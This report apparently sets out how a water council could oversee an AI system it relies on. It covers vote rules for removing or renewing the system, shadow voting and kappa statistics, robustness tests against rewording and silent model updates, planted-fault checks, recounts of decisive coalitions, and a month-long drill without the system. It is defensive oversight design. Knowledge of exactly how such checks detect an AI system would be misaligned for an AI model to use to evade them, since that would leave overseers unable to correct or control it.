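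Suppose the company always votes to keep its system on the water council. The table shows how many combinations of the other members' votes would end the system's role. If the company cannot vote, 5 votes remain and a motion needs 3 to pass.

| Rule | Everyone else attends | The town is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Removal motion, company votes | 1 of 16 | 0 of 8 |
| Renewal motion, company votes | 1 of 16 | 1 of 8 |
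| Removal motion, company excluded | 8 of 16 | 1 of 8 |
| Renewal motion, company excluded | 8 of 16 | 7 of 8 |

Expiry makes almost no difference while the company can vote, because its 4 votes and one ally's are enough to renew the system. Excluding the company from the vote makes a large difference when everyone attends. When the town is absent, the council also needs expiry, or the system will usually stay because its opponents lack the votes to remove it.

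An interested party can influence a renewal without voting on it. The Second Bank of the United States lent money to members of Congress and paid Senator Daniel Webster, who argued for renewing its charter. The water company should therefore not lobby on its system's renewal, although it may answer questions in writing. Neither that system nor any other the company controls should draft the renewal motion or assess the system's record.

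#### People who can still do the work

Congress used its power to let the First Bank expire, but it had not kept a good substitute to do the bank's work. The federal government then struggled to finance the War of 1812, and Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816.

A body that relies on an AI system should keep at least one person who can do the essential part of the job without it, and its own copy of the data in a format that person can use. A practice run without the system would show whether this works. The body should pay for this itself, because a supplier has little reason to keep its own replacement ready.

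This spending will look wasteful in every year the system works well, and members will be tempted to cut it. The water council therefore requires the hydrologist's post to be filled before it can renew the system at the end of each year.

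## Testing the arrangement before and after it takes effect

At the end of each year, the water council needs evidence to decide whether to renew its AI system. It can run some tests before the system has any influence, when a bad result does no harm, but others only work once members have begun to rely on the system.

### Shadow voting

In shadow voting, an agent votes on real proposals but the body does not count its votes. An adviser can take the same test if it has to end each opinion with "approve" or "reject".

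Xia and colleagues call *DAO-AI* (October 2025) the most systematic trial so far. It tested a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. For each proposal, the system collected the text, forum comments, similar past proposals, the votes so far and market data. It then chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth and gave its reasons.

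The system's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can already approximate the median voter. Copying the running vote count explains little of the match, because the system still matched 91.7% of results when given only the information available at the start.

But most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the votes on average. *DAO-AI* classifies 2,913 of the 3,382 proposals it analysed (86%) as calling for a change. Among proposals with a yes-or-no vote, the system matched 99% of the results on those calling for a change and 64% on the rest. The paper does not report how many proposals passed, but research on three other DAO platforms, cited in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti,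 Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026), found pass rates between about 75% and 90%. If the pass rate here was near the top of that range, a program that always voted yes would have done almost as well as the system. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the votes, the system matched only 54% of the results.

*DAO-AI* also reports how each DAO's token price changed after decisions. For yes-or-no proposals calling for a change, the price rose after 45.9% of the decisions the system supported and 45.7% of the decisions the DAOs adopted. The two sets contain nearly the same decisions, so the comparison can't show whether the system makes better decisions than the voters.

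### Why high agreement can mislead

Suppose an agent shadow-votes on 100 proposals, of which 92 pass.

| | Agent votes yes | Agent votes no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal passed | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Proposal failed | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The agent agrees with the result 93 times. An agent that always voted yes would agree 92 times without reading anything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce:

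κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agent votes yes 95% of the time and the body 92%. If their votes were unrelated, both would vote yes 87.4% of the time and both no 0.4% of the time, so they would agree 87.8% of the time. They actually agree 93% of the time, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.43. Kappa would be 1 if the agent always matched the body and 0 if it always voted yes.

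The agent also caught only 3 of the 8 proposals that failed. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 9% to 76%.

A model biased towards voting no can also match referendum results fairly often. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave language models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums. Grok, xAI's model, voted no on 45 and still matched the result on 29 of the 48.

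The water council has a worse problem because all 40 proposals in its record passed, so an agent that always voted yes would score 100%. The council's hydrologist could instead test the agent on 20 old proposals, changing one fact in each so that the proposal would lower the river below its safe minimum flow. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a similar check on three AI systems that decide consumer complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error to a complaint. All three responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in the relevant facts as to changes in writing style.

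Undecided proposals make better tests than old ones, because a model may have been trained on the outcomes of old ones. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One version of Anthropic's Claude Opus accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it claimed to recognise, whereas Guo would have expected it to accept about 5.

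The test should also use the type of ballot the agent will face. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared people's real votes with those of AI models given descriptions of the same people. The models matched 84.5% of choices in two-way US elections but less than 6% in a Swiss city's vote on many local projects. These models are now old, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on a yes-or-no test when members will rank several options, as they do on the water council.

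Shadow voting can't show how people will treat an agent once its votes count, because until then they have little reason to lobby its operator or word proposals to fool it.

### Rewording, reordering and changing the model

An agent's vote should stay the same when someone rewrites a proposal without changing its meaning. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of the same life-or-death vote. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die unless at least half choose B. The models chose B 4.3% of the time when the description stressed individual survival and 68.8% when it stressed everyone's survival. The descriptions weren't perfectly matched, because only one stated outright that choosing A was safe. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing the same odds as gains or losses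 changed the advice of all seven models it tested more than repeating a run did.

Ordinary rewording seems to have a smaller effect. Between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time in Priest's study, two versions of the same complaint in different styles led to different decisions about paying the customer. Some rewrites had changed the facts, and two AI auditors flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. Decisions still differed among rewrites that neither auditor had flagged. A council that rewords proposals for a test should therefore have someone else check that the facts are the same.

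The order of the options affects people's choices as well as those of AI systems. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) gives an example where changing only the order in which people see two projects reverses the group's choice. In *LLM Voting* (2024), reversing a list of 24 projects reshuffled the collective ranking produced by Meta's Llama 2. Each agent's reasons sounded convincing, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Newer systems may be steadier. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) had five chatbot set-ups score US policies twice a day for a month. The order changed each day, which probably explains most of a small extra variation of 0.08 to 0.20 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

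Changing the model can matter much more. Guo gave the same 183 papers to two versions of Claude Opus released about seven months apart. The newer version's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower. Rerunning either version on a smaller sample changed only one verdict. In a related comparison, the two versions ranked papers in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.73), so much of the difference came from their different thresholds for acceptance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that updates also changed how strictly models marked essays, in no consistent direction. A council therefore can't correct for an update by assuming that newer versions are stricter.

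The water council may not know that a model has changed. Vasilyev found three changes to chatbot services within the month that shifted the chatbots' judgements and left little or no trace on the screen. The council should give the model the same 20 test proposals before every meeting and compare its answers with earlier ones, even if the operator has reported no change.

For the full stability test, the council can reword each of its 40 old proposals, reverse the options, and run every version three times to measure ordinary variation. A system that always votes yes would pass this test, so the council must also test the system on the proposals with planted faults.

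### Recounting decisions without the agent

Once an agent is voting, the body can recount each decision without the agent's votes and report how often the result changes. Suppose the three users' associations all use proxies that run on one model and vote alike. The associations have 3 votes between them, the company has 4 and the town has 2. In a year with 30 proposals, removing the proxies' votes would change 6 results (20%) from pass to fail.

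But this recount misses every proposal the proxies blocked, because the council needs 5 yes votes whoever attends, so removing a no vote never changes the result. To count these proposals too, the council can reverse all the proxies' votes together, as it did with single members' votes in its past record. Reversing them changes the result whenever the company and the town disagree. If they disagreed on 9 of the 30 proposals, the proxies decided 30% of the results, including those of 3 proposals they blocked.

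A recount also misses an agent's effect on other people's votes. Balietti and colleagues studied 127,281 DAO proposals, where voters can usually see how the proposer voted. When the proposer had voted, their chosen option had an advantage of 45.6 percentage points. Removing the proposer's own votes reduced it only to 29.7 points. The rest may come from members following the proposer, or from proposers choosing options that were already popular. An adviser has no votes to remove, so the council has to rely on votes that members sealed before seeing the advice.

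### Tracking who decides

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human make-up of decisive coalitions over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. On the water council, this means listing the five minimal coalitions each year and recording whether people or software decided each member's vote.

| Members whose votes software decides | Coalitions where people decide every vote | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions where software decides every vote |
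|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One association | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All three associations | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All three associations and the town | 0 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, software can pass a proposal even if no person has decided how to vote on it. Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum human presence, which would prevent this. They would let each field set the minimum according to what its decisions need to be legitimate and reversible. If the water council required people to decide at least one member's vote in every minimal coalition, it would have to refuse the town's proxy or make one association vote in person again.

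The council should also watch for members who stop disagreeing with the system's advice. Suppose the two guardians questioned 6 of its first 30 forecasts but only 1 of the next 30. The council can check whether the forecasts have improved by comparing them with the flow the river gauge later recorded. If the errors are as large as before, the guardians are probably deferring to the system.

A more direct check is to plant errors. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice. A few times a year, the hydrologist could give the guardians a forecast with a serious mistake and correct it before the council votes. The guardians would know that some forecasts contain planted errors, which might usefully make them more careful.

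In RAND's interview, Boudreaux describes plans for "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Until those exist, a governing body has to put together its own checks.

### A month without the system

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the expertise, knowledge and procedures to do so. The most convincing test is to work through one full cycle without the agent. The water council sets river flows every month, so its drill lasts a month:

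1. The council turns off the members' proxies and withholds the system's forecasts. The system keeps running, but its forecasts go into a sealed file.
2. The hydrologist forecasts the river's flow from the council's own copy of the data.
3. The guardians brief the members, and a person from each member studies the proposals and votes.
4. After the vote, the council opens the file and compares both forecasts with the flow that the gauge records.
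5. Everyone involved lists the tasks that took too long or that nobody knew how to do.

The auditor may open the sealed file early if there is a risk of flooding. The first drill should be announced in advance, and later ones should come at short notice, because a supplier may fail with little warning.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for repeating the drill. In its model, good advice from AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, which shrinks the shared knowledge that depends on their learning. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), AI can leave people better off when it is moderately accurate but worse off when it is very accurate. This suggests that the council needs the drill most when the system is working well. However, the result comes from a mathematical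 model in a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, so it doesn't prove that a council would lose its skills.

A one-month drill can't show whether the hydrologist could manage for a year, or whether members would vote to remove a system they find convenient.

### When to stop

The council should write down which results would stop an agent before it runs the first test. Otherwise, members who like the agent can decide afterward that a bad result was good enough. Priest set in advance the rules for going ahead after a pilot, then ran the main analysis once on new complaints. Priest also reports that the limits for what counts as a small disparity were chosen after the results were seen, and treats them only as descriptive.

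The water council could give these limits to its outside auditor:

| Test | Result that stops the agent | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with planted faults | It misses more than 4 of 20 | Judgement |
| Rewording or reordering | Its usual answer changes on 5 or more of 40 proposals | Evidence on how often answers change, and judgement on how much is acceptable |
| New model version | Any change, until the new version passes the tests | Evidence that updates can change decisions |
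| Recount | One model decides more than a quarter of results | Judgement |
| Decisive coalitions | Software decides every vote in a minimal coalition | Judgement, in line with Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation |
| Planted errors in advice | The guardians miss 2 or more of 5 | Judgement |
| Month without the system | The forecast is late, or its error exceeds the river's safety margin | The council's timetable and river records |

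The limit for rewording allows for some changes by chance. If a system's answer had a 5% chance of changing on each proposal, it would change on 5 or more of the 40 proposals only about 5% of the time. If the chance were 20%, the system would fail the test about 92% of the time. The council should apply the limit separately to rewording and reordering. Priest's results make 5% a reasonable starting figure, but they come from consumer complaints, so the council should replace that figure once it has its own data.

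The council's response should depend on which test failed. If the guardians miss planted errors, the council should suspend the system's advice, but only until they are checking it properly again, because the system itself may be working well. If the month without the system goes badly, the council should keep the system running under closer checks, because switching it off immediately could leave it with no forecasts at all. The council should also hire or train someone who can do the forecasting, and repeat the drill within three months. It may revise any limit that rests on judgement, but only for later tests whose results nobody has seen.
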